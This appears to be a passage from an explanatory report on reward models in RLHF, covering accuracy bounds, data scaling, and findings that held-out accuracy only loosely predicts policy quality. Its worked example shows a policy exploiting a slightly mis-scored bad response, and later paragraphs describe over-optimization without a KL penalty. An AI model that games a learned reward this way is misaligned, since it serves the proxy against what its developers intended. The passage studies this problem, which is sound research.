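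An error of 1 in the estimated reward gap can be small enough for ranking. A choice probability of 80% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the model ranks 92% of such pairs correctly and predicts 75% of choices correctly, out of a possible 80%. Four times as much data would halve the error and raise the share of choices predicted correctly to 79.8%. Data beyond that would improve the estimates of the gaps but hardly improve the predictions of choices.

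The memory study shows that a model can predict preferences even when its guarantee is weak. With 12 features and about 230 training comparisons, the bound is 2.4 at LB = 1, which is worse than the guarantee for a constant reward. The fitted model still predicted 72.8% of new people's strong preferences.

### How accuracy grows with data

In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, going from 64,000 to one million comparisons would add about four points, though noise in the labels would eventually stop the improvement.

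A large reward model may learn almost nothing from a very small dataset. In experiments by Leo Gao and co-workers, which used a larger reward model in place of people, training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results little better than chance. The memory study needed far fewer because it fitted only a few weights to features that a language model had already extracted. Its model scored 72.8%, compared with 58.8% for the pretrained reward models, which suggests that a small amount of data from the right task can be more useful than a large amount from other tasks.

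### Does held-out accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. Regret is how far a policy's value falls short of the optimum, relative to the range of possible policy values. For a fixed data distribution that includes every state and action, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But however small the error threshold, some distributions allow a learned reward to meet it and still have an optimal policy with high regret.

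A fitted reward can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy, because the policy may concentrate on behaviour that is rare in the data. Suppose one bad response has a true reward of 0 and makes up 0.5% of the data, while all other responses have a reward of 1. If the fitted reward is correct except that it assigns 2 to the bad response, its average error is only 0.01, and its held-out accuracy on random pairs of responses falls by less than half a percentage point. Yet the policy that maximizes the fitted reward always chooses the bad response.

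Fluri and colleagues show that regularization doesn't remove the problem. In this example, if the reference model matches the data, the bad response still has a probability of 99% under a KL penalty with β = 0.1. With β = 1, the probability falls to 1.3%, but results on other prompts get worse, as described earlier.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves all rankings unchanged, but it can change the trained policy. If a reference model gives two responses equally often and their reward gap is 1, a policy trained with β = 0.1 picks the better one over 99.9% of the time with the original rewards and 52.5% of the time with the rescaled ones. Pukdee and colleagues cite several recent findings that rewards with higher variance are more effective for training language models.

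Experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the policy trained with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two in a synthetic setting, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with the most accurate ones.

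The results also depend on how strongly the reward is optimized. In the summarization experiments described earlier, the same ordinary reward model improved the policy with a KL penalty and ruined it without one. A milder form of this effect appears in Liu and colleagues' test, which used the PRISM reward to pick the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates. The average score of the chosen answers under the separate reward model rose from 253 with 20 candidates to 295 with 40, then fell to 244 with 128, although the PRISM reward and its held-out accuracy stayed the same.
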